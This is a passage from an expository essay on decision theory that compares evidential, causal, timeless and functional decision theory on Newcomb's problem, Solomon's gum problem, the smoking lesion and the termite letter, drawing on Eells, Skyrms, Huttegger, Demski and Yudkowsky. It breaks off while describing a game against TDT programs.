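The defense assumes that the gene influences her choice only through her desires, and that she can observe those desires. Yudkowsky points out that introspection can fail, and he made the desire in Newcomb's Soda subconscious so that nobody could notice it.

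EDT can still recommend chewing if her introspection is imperfect. Suppose she has only a vague sense of her cravings, so that her chance of having the gene is 53% if she chews and 47% if she abstains. Her risk is then 50.9% if she chews and 52.4% if she abstains, so EDT recommends chewing. If the two chances of having the gene are equally far above and below 50%, EDT recommends abstaining only once the gap between them reaches nearly 8 percentage points.

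The gene might also work through something other than desire. If it made people put gum in their mouths without thinking, chewing wouldn't be a choice, and decision theory wouldn't apply. A harder case is a gene that distorts reasoning, perhaps by making carriers too easily persuaded that gum is good for them. A carrier would feel no craving, but she would find the argument for chewing convincing. If she couldn't tell whether the argument or the gene had convinced her, chewing would still be evidence that she has the gene.

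But suppose the gene makes people accept CDT. An agent usually knows which decision theory she accepts, so she has this evidence before she chooses, just as she would with a craving. The defense therefore requires only that the gene work through something she can detect before she chooses, whether or not it is a desire.

### Eells's metatickles

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has some inclination she can detect. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out his argument. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what she believes and desires when she chooses, she already has whatever evidence the act would have given her. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle, though it need not involve any sensation.

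Eells also made use of the agent's tentative decisions. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes a version of his argument in which a fully rational agent works out the evidential values, inclines toward one act, and is aware of doing so. In Newcomb's problem, the reasoning would go like this:

1. She compares $900,000 with $101,000 and leans toward one box.
2. She notices this, and infers that the predictor probably foresaw it and filled the box.
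3. If her leaning has already told her everything that her final choice could tell her about the box, the chance that it is full is now the same whichever choice she makes.
4. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, and she changes her mind.

Her new leaning suggests that the box is empty after all, but this gives her no reason to change back, because taking both boxes still gets her $1,000 more than taking one. Eells concluded that EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes and chewing the gum.

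Step 3 is the doubtful one, because a predictor good enough to foresee her first inclination might also foresee her change of mind, and then her final choice is still evidence about what is in the box. Whether she can ever know as much about her own choice as the predictor does depends on what information each of them has.

Eells's original defense of EDT relied on an assumption about how common causes relate to their effects. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (online edition 2022), Eells and Sober defend EDT without that assumption, and hold that the defense depends on the nature of rational deliberation rather than the nature of causality. What happens while an agent deliberates therefore matters a good deal, and Huttegger thinks Eells and Jeffrey had treated it rather casually.

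### Getting stuck

Brian Skyrms built a model of deliberation in which the agent may never get as far as step 4. Let x be how likely she thinks it is that she will end up taking both boxes. Let p₁ be the chance that the opaque box is full given that she takes only that box, and p₂ the chance that it is full given that she takes both. Skyrms assumed that

- x rises while taking both boxes has the higher evidential value, and falls while taking one does
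- the gap between p₁ and p₂ shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

The two choices have equal evidential value when 1,000,000p₁ = 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000, which means a gap of 0.001 between p₁ and p₂. Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is her probability of taking two boxes, so that it is 0.8 when she is undecided. As she grows surer that she will take one box, the gap narrows, and she stops when it reaches 0.001, with x at about 0.03%. If she were any surer, two boxes would look better and her confidence would fall back. She therefore remains 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on two boxes only if she started out more than 99.97% sure that she would take them.

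Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent feels some urgency about acting and so avoids indecision as the deadline approaches. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences about outcomes, and that Eells was therefore proposing a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead the agent to take two boxes rather than one.

Huttegger's model keeps Skyrms's first assumption and changes the second. In Skyrms's model, the gap between p₁ and p₂ narrows only as the agent becomes more certain, so it stops narrowing when her confidence stops changing. Huttegger instead lets p₁ and p₂ move toward each other for as long as they differ. He reasons that if her choice would still be evidence about the box, she may have more to learn about herself, and that a tie between the two choices doesn't give her a reason to stop thinking.

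In the simplest version, p₁ and p₂ always add up to 1. If they start at 0.9 and 0.1, she leans toward taking one box at first, but starts to lean toward taking both once p₂ rises above 0.4995 and p₁ falls below 0.5005. She ends up certain that she will take both boxes, and she gives even odds that the million is there because p₁ and p₂ have to add up to 1. When Huttegger lets them vary separately, she still becomes certain that she will take both boxes, and with a further stipulation she can also become certain that the opaque box is empty.

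The model shows that an evidential agent can reason her way to two boxes without any causal principle in her decision rule, and that Skyrms's state of indecision is fragile, because any further narrowing of the gap moves her out of it. But Huttegger assumes that the gap closes, and he acknowledges that it may not. Deliberation can go in circles, and the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Huttegger says that an agent who believes this doesn't regard herself as acting "with integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts.

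Huttegger treats this as a special kind of case. It is also a natural way to imagine Newcomb's problem, since a predictor that scans brains might well find things that reflection would never reveal. Even a small finding would be enough, because with these payoffs EDT recommends one box whenever p₁ is more than a tenth of a percentage point above p₂ at the end of deliberation. In the gum example, it took a difference of nearly 8 points for EDT to recommend abstaining. An evidential agent who knows herself well but imperfectly could therefore take one box and chew the gum, the pair of answers Nozick asked about.

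This doesn't work as a general answer to Nozick, because it depends on the size of the prizes. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the difference between p₁ and p₂ would have to exceed 10 percentage points, and the same agent might well take both boxes.

Lewis objected to the tickle defense for a different reason. In a 1981 passage that Huttegger quotes, he granted that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. (Lewis used "Newcomb problem" broadly, so this covers the gum too.) But he thought decision theory should also serve partly rational agents, who can't quite tell how strong their desires are or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since the agent has to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that we can compare the best versions of two theories without considering who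 is able to follow them. That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but a person with only a hazy idea of her own cravings still has to decide about gum, and CDT can guide her however well she knows herself.

### Preferences and procedures

*preferences:decision theory :: data:code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the tickle defense to distinguish the two problems. The post agrees that precommitment is useful in Newcomb's problem and useless in Solomon's, but denies that this is the fundamental difference. The gum gene works by giving people a preference. An EDT agent must know its preferences to calculate utilities, so it already knows whether it is in the high-risk group. Newcomb's predictor, however, responds to the agent's decision procedure. The title compares preferences to the data a program reads, and the decision procedure to the program's code.

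A commenter answered with an example about sunscreen. Ten percent of people burn easily. Of those, 90% wear sunscreen, compared with 10% of everyone else. So half of sunscreen wearers burn easily, but only about 1% of non-wearers do. Sunscreen protects everyone, but the commenter says that someone who follows EDT and doesn't know which type they are would leave it off.

The author replied that EDT doesn't tell you to reason as if you were a random member of a group. The example tends to support this reply. People who burn easily presumably wear sunscreen because they have burned before, so someone who has no idea whether she burns isn't much like them and shouldn't take their habits as evidence about her own skin.

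Other commenters noted that genes could influence a choice through the decision procedure, for instance by making people evidential decision theorists. Suppose that a gene does this and also causes abscesses. Abscesses are then correlated with the carriers' decision procedure rather than with any preference, but committing in advance to reason differently wouldn't rid them of the gene. Conversely, the post's author recommends acquiring a preference for keeping your word. If other people respond to that preference, acquiring it early helps, even though it isn't part of the decision procedure. Whether a case involves a preference or a procedure therefore doesn't determine whether a commitment helps. The author also grants that preferences can always be rewritten as part of the procedure and vice versa, which makes it hard to see how the distinction could be the fundamental one.

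The post's second claim is that EDT recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already foreseen whatever EDT decides, so the agent should take both even if EDT's decision is to take one and the predictor has therefore filled the box. Two-boxing is then the only decision the agent would not revise on reflection.

A commenter objected that this argument requires supposing one act while evaluating another. An EDT agent evaluates one-boxing by supposing that she takes one box, and she can't then take two within the same supposition. The objection is correct for EDT as usually defined.

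Eells's argument isn't open to quite the same objection, because his agent has an inclination at one time and acts later, so she is holding fixed something she has observed in herself. The forum argument leaves out this interval, and with it the premise it needs, that by the time the agent acts, she knows everything about herself that the predictor used.

### Whether an ideal reasoner can face Solomon's problem

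Suppose every agent in a population knows the gum table, puts the chance of having the gene at 50%, and follows EDT exactly. If they all abstain, carriers abstain as often as everyone else, so abstaining is no evidence about the gene. If a deliberate decision to chew would be no evidence either, the risk is 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, so they should all chew. If they all do, chewing is still no evidence of the gene, and EDT still recommends it. So the correlation that was supposed to make EDT recommend the wrong choice can't exist among agents who follow EDT.

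Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls the smoking version of Solomon's problem ill-posed because people with the lesion are supposed to be more likely to smoke, but this can't be true of agents who all do whatever EDT recommends.

The argument has a gap, because if everyone abstains, nothing in the population shows what chewing would indicate. Suppose agents occasionally chew by mistake, and carriers do so more often. Chewing would then be a sign of the gene, and a slip rate among carriers about 1.4 times that of other people would be enough for EDT to recommend abstaining. But an agent who decides to chew after working through the argument knows that she isn't slipping, so statistics about slips don't apply to her.

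Self-knowledge can make an act uninformative about whatever influenced it, but it doesn't change the act's effects. An evidential agent therefore can't use the same argument to dismiss every inconvenient statistic. For example, what we know about jumping off cliffs also comes mostly from people who weren't following EDT, but knowing why you jumped wouldn't help you predict whether you will be hurt when you land.

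In Newcomb's problem, it matters that the predictor examines each person. Suppose that everyone follows EDT and takes one box, except for a few people who take both, and that the predictor is as accurate about these few as about the rest. Taking both boxes is then still excellent evidence of an empty box, so EDT still recommends taking one. Unlike the predictor, the gene does not respond to anyone's choice, so nothing maintains the correlation between gene and choice once carriers and noncarriers reason alike.

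In *Is EDT correct*, a later forum discussion, one writer tries to construct a Solomon-like problem that an ideal reasoner could still face. The writer imagines a law of physics that influences both whether agents chew gum and how many planets exist, but counts the attempt as a failure. The law would have to influence chewing through the impulses that evolution produces, and an agent who accounts for what she knows about her own thinking should find that chewing gives her no further evidence about the planets.

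A reader of Demski's post suggested a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent thinks it has an even chance of success, but she can give up 10 to run a computation that will change her estimate to 1% or 99%. Running the computation and attempting the mission only if the result is 99% has an expected value of 34.5, while attempting it without the computation has an expected value of −450. The reader argued that an EDT agent would attempt it without the computation, because agents usually attempt the mission only after computing a 99% chance, so attempting it would be evidence of success. Demski replied that an EDT agent conditions on everything she knows, including that she hasn't run the computation. The reader largely conceded, but thought the example still gave an idea of how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

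### Robots that cannot read their own preferences

Demski's own version uses an agent of that sort. His robots can use their utilities in calculations but have no other access to them. Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, who gain 10 from smoking. The rest lose 1 if they smoke, because they have to get something to smoke. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. Every robot assigns a utility of −100 to being destroyed.

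| | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, destroyed | −90 | −100 |
| Smoke-lover, not destroyed | 10 | 0 |
| Other robot, destroyed | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, not destroyed | −1 | 0 |

Each robot knows this table but not which type it is, so it calculates the chance of being destroyed for each type. The robots use their preferences without knowing them, contrary to the forum post's claim that an EDT agent must know its preferences to use them.

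Demski assumes that every robot occasionally smokes at random, say 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers smoked no more than this, smoking would not be evidence that a robot was on the list, and under EDT they should smoke for the extra 10. If they all smoked, smoking would be almost certain proof that a robot was on the list, and they should stop. They therefore settle on a rate in between. Equations that a reader worked out put it at 1.5% when there are equal numbers of each type. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover instead of 50%, and the added risk of 10 percentage points exactly cancels the extra 10 from smoking.

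The smoke-lovers therefore give up nearly all their smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway. A smoke-lover that uses causal decision theory (CDT) smokes, because smoking scores −40 and abstaining scores −50. Demski thought this was a case where we really do need CDT. He admitted that the robots are badly designed, but thought they were not an especially bad model of how little people know about what they value.

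Johannes Treutlein replied with different payoffs for the same robots. No robot minds being destroyed, and not smoking is always worth 0. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is going to destroy, but −90 to one that survives, because it later becomes terribly sick. Other robots get −100 from smoking either way. Only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so an evidential smoke-lover infers from its own smoking that it will be destroyed, smokes, and gets 10. A causal smoke-lover keeps its prior 50% chance of being destroyed, calculates that smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and so abstains and gets 0. This time the robot following CDT does worse, even though it is right about what causes what.

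Another reader defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's case as a story about a magic sword, which helps good people do heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. If you don't know whether you are good and most people around you are evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone, even if you are good. A real person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and take this as a sign of goodness, but the robots have no such feelings. The story is persuasive for someone who has only the population figures, but a robot that finds itself choosing to smoke has further evidence, and the two sides disagree about whether it may use that evidence while it is still choosing.

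Demski called Treutlein's example excellent and proposed a rule that compares each act with its alternative while holding fixed the probabilities implied by that act. He abandoned it when Treutlein showed that it could still favor abstaining in the new case.

Treutlein attributed the problem to how the robots calculate expected utility. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other type, but evaluates that possibility using a smoke-lover's utilities. If it used each type's own utilities, both types would do the same calculation and reach the same decision, so their decisions would be no evidence of their type. In Demski's case, the expected utility of smoking would be 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and that of abstaining would be −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that don't enjoy it, and EDT and CDT would agree.

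## Timeless decision theory on both problems

On Eells's account, an evidential agent who knows herself well enough chews the gum but also takes both boxes. Yudkowsky wanted one theory that recommends chewing the gum and taking only one box. He thought it unsatisfying to apply the tickle defense to the gum but not to the boxes without a reason for the difference. His timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps most of CDT but changes what an agent supposes when she considers choosing differently.

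### Causal diagrams and two calculators

Yudkowsky builds on the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. In one example, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, the rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences how slippery the pavement is.

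Seeing that the pavement is wet gives you reason to think it rained, but wetting it yourself with a bucket doesn't, although the pavement is just as slippery either way. To work out what an action would bring about, Pearl deletes the arrows in a causal graph that lead into the variable you are acting on, sets that variable to the value you want, and follows the arrows that lead out of it. CDT evaluates acts in this way. In EDT, an act counts as an observation, like noticing that the pavement is wet, so you also revise the probabilities of the act's causes.

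A diagram also implies that if neither of two events influences the other, and you already know everything that influences both, then learning about one will tell you nothing more about the other. Yudkowsky describes a case in which an ordinary diagram gets this wrong.

One calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to calculate 678 × 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know they work, but you haven't done the multiplication yourself. Someone you trust tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider them equally likely.

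You are sure that the displays will agree, so you should put the chance that both show 669,186 at 50%. You might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if it shows 669,186 and the calculator on Neptune shows 669,168. An ordinary diagram would make the displays independent, so the chance that both show 669,186 would be only 25%. The calculators are too far apart for either display to influence the other in time. They may have come from the same factory, but their shared history adds no information because you already know the complete state of both machines.

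You don't know what 678 × 987 is. Yudkowsky represents this uncertainty with an extra node for the computation's output, and draws an arrow from the node to each display. He doesn't mean that the number physically acts on the circuits. Without the node, relying on the diagram would lead you to make bad bets.

He uses "computation" to mean something fully specified, such as 678 × 987, which has the same output wherever anyone works it out. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm rather than a computation in this sense, since its output depends on the number you give it. He also treats a decision as the output of a computation, which is someone's reasoning about a particular problem from particular beliefs and preferences. That reasoning might run in more than one place, as the multiplication can.

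In a 2009 summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky puts the rule in one sentence, which begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent supposes that this output is different everywhere the computation runs, including in any simulation of her. With N for the output, and the other symbols as in CDT's formula, the value of an act is

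T(A) = Σᵢ P(N = A □→ Sᵢ) · u(A & Sᵢ)

Timeless decision theory's formula has N = A where CDT's has A. A timeless agent asks what would happen if her computation output the act, instead of what would happen if she performed it, as a causal agent does.

### Newcomb's problem

To make the prediction concrete, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and runs the copy through the whole problem, including a recording that says the opaque box is already full or empty. If the copy takes one box, the predictor puts the million in Andy's opaque box. At 8 a.m. Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

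The node for Andy's computation has one arrow to the copy's choice and another to his own. The copy's choice has an arrow to the contents of the box. Andy's winnings depend on those contents and on what he takes. TDT and CDT change different parts of this diagram:

| What Andy supposes | The copy's choice | The opaque box | His winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT: the computation outputs "one box" | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
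| TDT: the computation outputs "both boxes" | Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| CDT: he takes one box at 8 a.m. | Left as it was | Full with probability q | q × $1,000,000 |
| CDT: he takes both boxes at 8 a.m. | Left as it was | Full with probability q | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

On TDT, "one box" is the better output, so the computation outputs it, both in the copy at 7 and in Andy at 8. Both choices depend on the result of the same reasoning, and Andy's choice at 8 has no effect on the copy's choice at 7.

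If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and makes that arrow 90% reliable. The two outputs are then worth $900,000 and $101,000. These are the figures that EDT compares, and also the figures that a causal agent compares when she can bind herself a week early. (He admits that this way of handling a fallible predictor is rather ad hoc, because causal diagrams aren't well suited to reasoning about how one piece of reasoning approximates another.)

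Unlike Eells's evidential agent, a timeless agent who notices that she is about to take one box doesn't change her mind. She may be nearly certain that the box is full, but to consider taking both, she has to suppose that her computation had a different output, in which case the box is probably empty. *Functional Decision Theory* gives this answer to people who expect such an agent to reconsider at the last moment.

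Yudkowsky objects that CDT makes the agent treat himself as a special case. Suppose Bob, a causal theorist, has watched a thousand games and can tell from each player's choice what the box will hold. On his own turn, he cuts the arrows leading into his choice in the causal graph, and so treats the choice as unrelated to what the box holds.

A third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. If the box was full for 63 of the last 100 players, and Bob gives himself the same chance, he expects to gain $215 from the bet. He presses the button, but the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and he loses his $100.

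Yudkowsky grants that a causal agent who already knows what he will choose won't make this mistake. Bob can reason that he is a two-boxer, that his box is therefore almost certainly empty, and that he should take both boxes and decline the bet. So the example doesn't refute CDT, but it shows that Bob must predict his winnings using a correlation he has to ignore when comparing his options.

A causal agent may want to avoid learning when the predictor moves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor waits and fills the box after seeing the choice. A 10% chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth $100,000, so a causal agent who doesn't know when the predictor moves takes one box, and with a good predictor he probably gets the million. If a friend offers, before the predictor has done anything, to tell him whether it will move before or after he chooses, he should pay the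 friend to keep quiet, because he would probably hear that the predictor will move first. He would then take both boxes, and the predictor, foreseeing this, would leave the opaque one empty. A timeless agent takes one box whatever the friend tells her, so she has no reason to refuse the information.

### Solomon's problem

Yudkowsky recognises that if everyone who had read the second study reasoned alike and chewed, chewing would not be evidence of the gene. He therefore invents a population in which the correlation still holds.

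In this population, people evolved to follow EDT without the tickle defense. About 50,000 years ago they began drawing tables of death rates on cave walls, and they gave up gum to reassure themselves that they didn't carry CGTA. Abstaining harmed carriers so much that a mutation spread among them, and only among them, that made them use a different decision procedure and chew. So everyone without CGTA now runs procedure E, which outputs "abstain", and everyone with CGTA runs procedure X, which outputs "chew".

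It follows that every chewer has the gene and no abstainer does, so 89% of chewers die of abscesses and 11% of abstainers do. (These are as close to the 90% and 10% of Yudkowsky's first study as his table of death rates allows.)

His diagram for one member of this population, Louie, then needs these arrows:

- from the gene to the risk of abscesses
- from the gene to what Louie does, because the gene determines which procedure he runs
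- from the outputs of E and X to what he does, although only the procedure that he runs makes a difference
- from chewing to the risk of abscesses.

No arrow leads from the output of either procedure to the gene. If X's output were "abstain", every carrier would give up gum but still have the gene, and carriers' death rate would rise from 89% to 99%. People without the gene run E, so they would still abstain and their death rate would stay at 11%. "Chew" is therefore the better output for X.

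Louie may not know which procedure he runs. If g is his chance of having the gene, his risk of death is

- if X outputs "chew": 0.89g + 0.11(1 − g)
- if X outputs "abstain": 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g)

Under TDT, chewing is better by 0.1g, which is 5 percentage points if g is 50%. Under CDT the gap is 6.5 points, because CDT supposes that Louie chews whether or not he has the gene. TDT changes only the output of X, which doesn't affect Louie if he is running E.

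Yudkowsky doesn't tell Louie what to do at this stage, because he has described the diagram but not yet the rule for choosing. Chewing follows once he states the rule. (He also remarks that gum and abscesses are independent once we know who has the gene. This must be a slip, since his own table shows gum helping in both groups, and Louie has no reason to chew unless it does.)

An evidential theorist in Louie's position thinks that if he abstained, he probably wouldn't have the gene. According to Yudkowsky, he is imagining that his own decision changes while every other carrier's stays the same, although they all run the same computation. If he imagined all their decisions changing together, abstaining would no longer be a sign of good health, and he would see only that carriers had lost the protection of gum.

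### No earlier act of commitment

The theories differ in what they allow to change when an agent considers choosing differently:

| | The prediction in Newcomb's problem | The gene in the gum problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Changes | Changes |
| CDT | Stays fixed | Stays fixed |
| TDT | Changes | Stays fixed |
| CDT, considering a commitment made in time | Changes | Stays fixed |

The last two rows match, so TDT recommends taking one box and chewing gum, the acts that a causal agent would have committed to in advance. The timeless agent doesn't have to commit in advance, or even to have heard of the problem before the predictor acts. An early commitment helps because it influences both the prediction and the later act. The computation node in the diagram also influences both, and it isn't tied to a particular time.

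The match isn't exact, because a commitment has to come before the prediction. If the predictor worked through Andy's reasoning before he was born, a commitment would be useless by CDT's standards, but TDT would still recommend taking one box, as Gloria would.

Yudkowsky's charge that CDT is dynamically inconsistent requires the prediction to vary with the agent's late decision while her soda stays fixed. TDT allows this, but the calculator example supports only part of TDT. It supports the claim that someone who is uncertain about a computation should expect it to give the same result wherever it is run. A causal theorist can accept this claim. She can add the extra node to her graph, use it to predict that Andy's choice will match his copy's, and still hold that Andy should vary only what he can influence at 8 a.m.

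Yudkowsky says that using these diagrams doesn't commit anyone to deciding by TDT. The rule for choosing needs its own defense, and his defense relies heavily on the fact that timeless agents end up with the money. Two-boxers don't accept this as a test of the rule.

### Where to draw the arrows

The table above depends on drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction but not to the gene. Pearl's methods use experiments to find which variables cause which, but nobody has a comparable method for finding which things depend on a computation's output. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky admits to "visible incompletenesses" here, especially where one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly, as most real predictors would have to. He argues that TDT is still at least an improvement, because the usual versions of CDT also take their counterfactuals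 as given.

In the gum problem, Yudkowsky's story gives a reason to draw an arrow from a decision to the agent's own genes, though it seems obvious that no such arrow should exist. The mutation spread because it made carriers chew. If the output of X had always been "abstain", earlier carriers would have died at the higher rate, and probably fewer of them would have passed on the gene. A diagram that included this history would have a chain of arrows from the output of X, through the habits of Louie's ancestors, to his chance of having the gene.

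Suppose half the population carries the gene. Louie's risk is then 50% if X outputs "chew", and 55% if X outputs "abstain" and the gene is just as common. But if generations of abstaining would have left fewer than about 44% of people with the gene, the risk with "abstain" falls below 50%, and under TDT Louie should give up gum. He would be giving it up to avoid a gene he already has or lacks, which is the reasoning that Nozick called wild.

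A defender of TDT could say that Louie should hold his genes fixed because they were settled before he began to deliberate. That reply is awkward for a one-boxer, since the predictor had also settled the contents of the box beforehand. A better reply is that Louie's ancestors weren't running quite the same computation as he is, because they had different evidence and different lives. The strength of this reply depends on how similar two pieces of reasoning must be to count as the same computation. Yudkowsky's standard can't be very strict, since he treats two carriers who each ask whether they should chew as running the same computation.

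The tickle defense can also work in the invented population. Only carriers reason in a non-evidential way, so if Louie notices how he reasons, he knows that he has the gene. EDT then compares 89% with 99% and also advises him to chew. TDT and EDT therefore give Louie different advice only if he can't tell how he makes decisions.

The verdict doesn't depend on such a strange population. Suppose the gene works through cravings, and everyone uses the same decision procedure but starts from different cravings. Leaving aside the history of the gene, there is still no arrow from anyone's decision to her genes, so TDT still recommends chewing. This is the common-sense view that choosing doesn't change your DNA, which causal theorists held all along.

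### Supposing something impossible

The computation 678 × 987 outputs 669,186 and couldn't have output anything else. If Andy's decision is also the output of a fixed computation, then only one output is possible, and when he supposes another, he supposes something as impossible as 678 × 987 equaling a different number.

Yudkowsky accepts this and says that every agent who deliberates is in the same position. He thinks what matters is whether the agent knows that the world she is imagining is impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. Similarly, a timeless agent who is still deciding doesn't know which output is impossible. But a causal agent in Andy's position imagines that he takes one box and his copy takes both, although he knows that they run the same computation.

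This reply is weak because an experienced timeless agent knows that TDT recommends one box, so she can be almost certain which output is impossible before she starts. Yudkowsky says that she doesn't know it as a logical fact as long as she admits the slightest chance that further thought will change her mind, but this makes his reply depend heavily on that slight chance.

The causal theorist can also deny that the world she imagines is inconsistent. She can suppose that something outside Andy interferes at 8 a.m. and presses the button for one box, whatever his computation outputs. Such a world is unusual but possible, and in it the box holds whatever the predictor put there based on its prediction about Andy. Yudkowsky himself attributes this argument to an imaginary causal theorist.

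He answers that a timeless agent can test her predictions by trying the other option once out of curiosity. If she takes both boxes, she finds the opaque one empty, as she predicted. An evidential agent without the gene would find his prediction wrong. Such an agent expects frequent abscesses if he chews gum, but if abscesses weren't fatal and he chewed it for a few months, he would have even fewer than before. A causal agent who knew he was a two-boxer would expect the opaque box to be empty, but would find a million dollars in it if he tried taking only that box.

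Yudkowsky grants that the test can't settle the matter, because the theories disagree about what would have happened if people had chosen differently, and nobody can observe that. A causal theorist will add that if an agent takes one box out of curiosity and the predictor foresaw that curiosity, the agent hasn't tested what would have happened if the prediction had stayed the same.

Even if we allow impossible suppositions, we need to know how many of their consequences to accept. If 678 × 987 were 669,168, then adding another 987 would make 679 × 987 equal 670,155, which is also false. We could continue until we had changed all of arithmetic. An agent who supposes that her computation had a different output needs to change the prediction, leave her genes unchanged, and limit what else she changes. It is clear enough what to change in the case of Andy and his exact copy, but that is because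 the example stipulates that both run the same computation.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper puts off the formal version of TDT and gives only its core, because he wanted to add further steps modelled on Jeffrey's work on whether an agent would stand by her choice after making it. In 2017 he and Nate Soares published a successor, functional decision theory (FDT), which does have a formula. With V for the value of the outcome, P for the agent's probabilities, G for her diagram, and "do" for Pearl's procedure of cutting arrows, the two theories compare

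- CDT: the expected value of V given do(Act = a)
- FDT: the expected value of V given do(FDT(P, G) = a)

FDT(P, G) is a node for the output of the agent's own decision function, given her beliefs and her diagram. The idea is the same as in TDT, but *Functional Decision Theory* also gives a name, "subjunctive dependence", to the relation that the arrows represent. The displays of two working calculators that add the same numbers are related in this way because both depend on the same sum. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors aren't, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

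Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer the argument from dominance. The two-boxer holds the prediction fixed and changes the act, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. If we instead hold the prediction's *accuracy* fixed, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between the theories. That seems right, but it applies to FDT's notion as much as to CDT's.

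The version of Solomon's problem used here is the smoking variant with a lesion. People with the lesion have preferences on which smoking is worth $1,000, and people without it have preferences on which smoking costs $1. An agent might therefore be running either of two decision functions, and she can't tell which. Neither function has a causal arrow to the lesion or the cancer. If p is her chance of having the lesion, the expected gain from smoking is p × $1,000, because the output of the function that goes with the lesion makes a difference only if she runs that function. This is Louie's calculation with dollars in place of deaths. The agent also resembles the robots in Demski's later example, which used their preferences without knowing what they were.

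Although their theory gives the answer they wanted on the lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with Eells that it is contrived to suppose that people don't know their own desires. They also say the problem is unfair to EDT, because the correlation would vanish in a population of agents who followed EDT. This is a large concession, since the contrast with Solomon's problem was half of Yudkowsky's original argument.

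They replace it with a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends you a letter only if exactly one of these holds:

- you have no termites, and you will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter
- you have termites, and you won't pay.

An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. FDT recommends refusing, because whether you would pay affects whether you get a letter but not whether you have termites. People who pay lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound, and they have termites as often as everyone else. CDT also recommends refusing.

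In this problem, a single choice is connected with both the letter, which depends on it, and the termites, which don't. The problem therefore tests the same distinction as the pair of problems about boxes and gum. It also avoids the objection that a sensible evidential agent would discount the correlation, because here the predictor guarantees that the correlation holds.

FDT has the same difficulties with arrows and impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula requires a correct diagram as input, and they say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation may be the largest open problem for the theory. They also say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a good account of impossible suppositions, though they consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if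 an unproved conjecture were false, and people can reason to some extent about how others' predictions depend on them.

The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. A mathematician exploring a false conjecture can follow its consequences anywhere and is pleased to reach a contradiction, but an agent needs a definite answer about a box before she reaches a contradiction.

Yudkowsky and Soares found that the agent can't avoid the difficulty by imagining that she used a different procedure, even though this supposition is at least possible. The predictor foresees what her *actual* procedure will output. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that procedure had output something else, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

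Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, pitted FDT against other theories in a simulated evolutionary environment and argued that it also does well on standard problems in game theory. Such results bear on which agents prosper, but they can't show that an agent should suppose her computation had a different output, because causal theorists already agree that one-boxers prosper when a predictor is present.

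### A game in which CDT wins

In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a reader described a game in which a player does better by not using TDT. You submit a program to play against programs that run TDT. In each match, both players score 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 6 and the cooperator scores 0. The TDT programs have read your program's code, but they can't identify their opponent in a given match, so they assign equal probability to facing your program and facing another TDT program.

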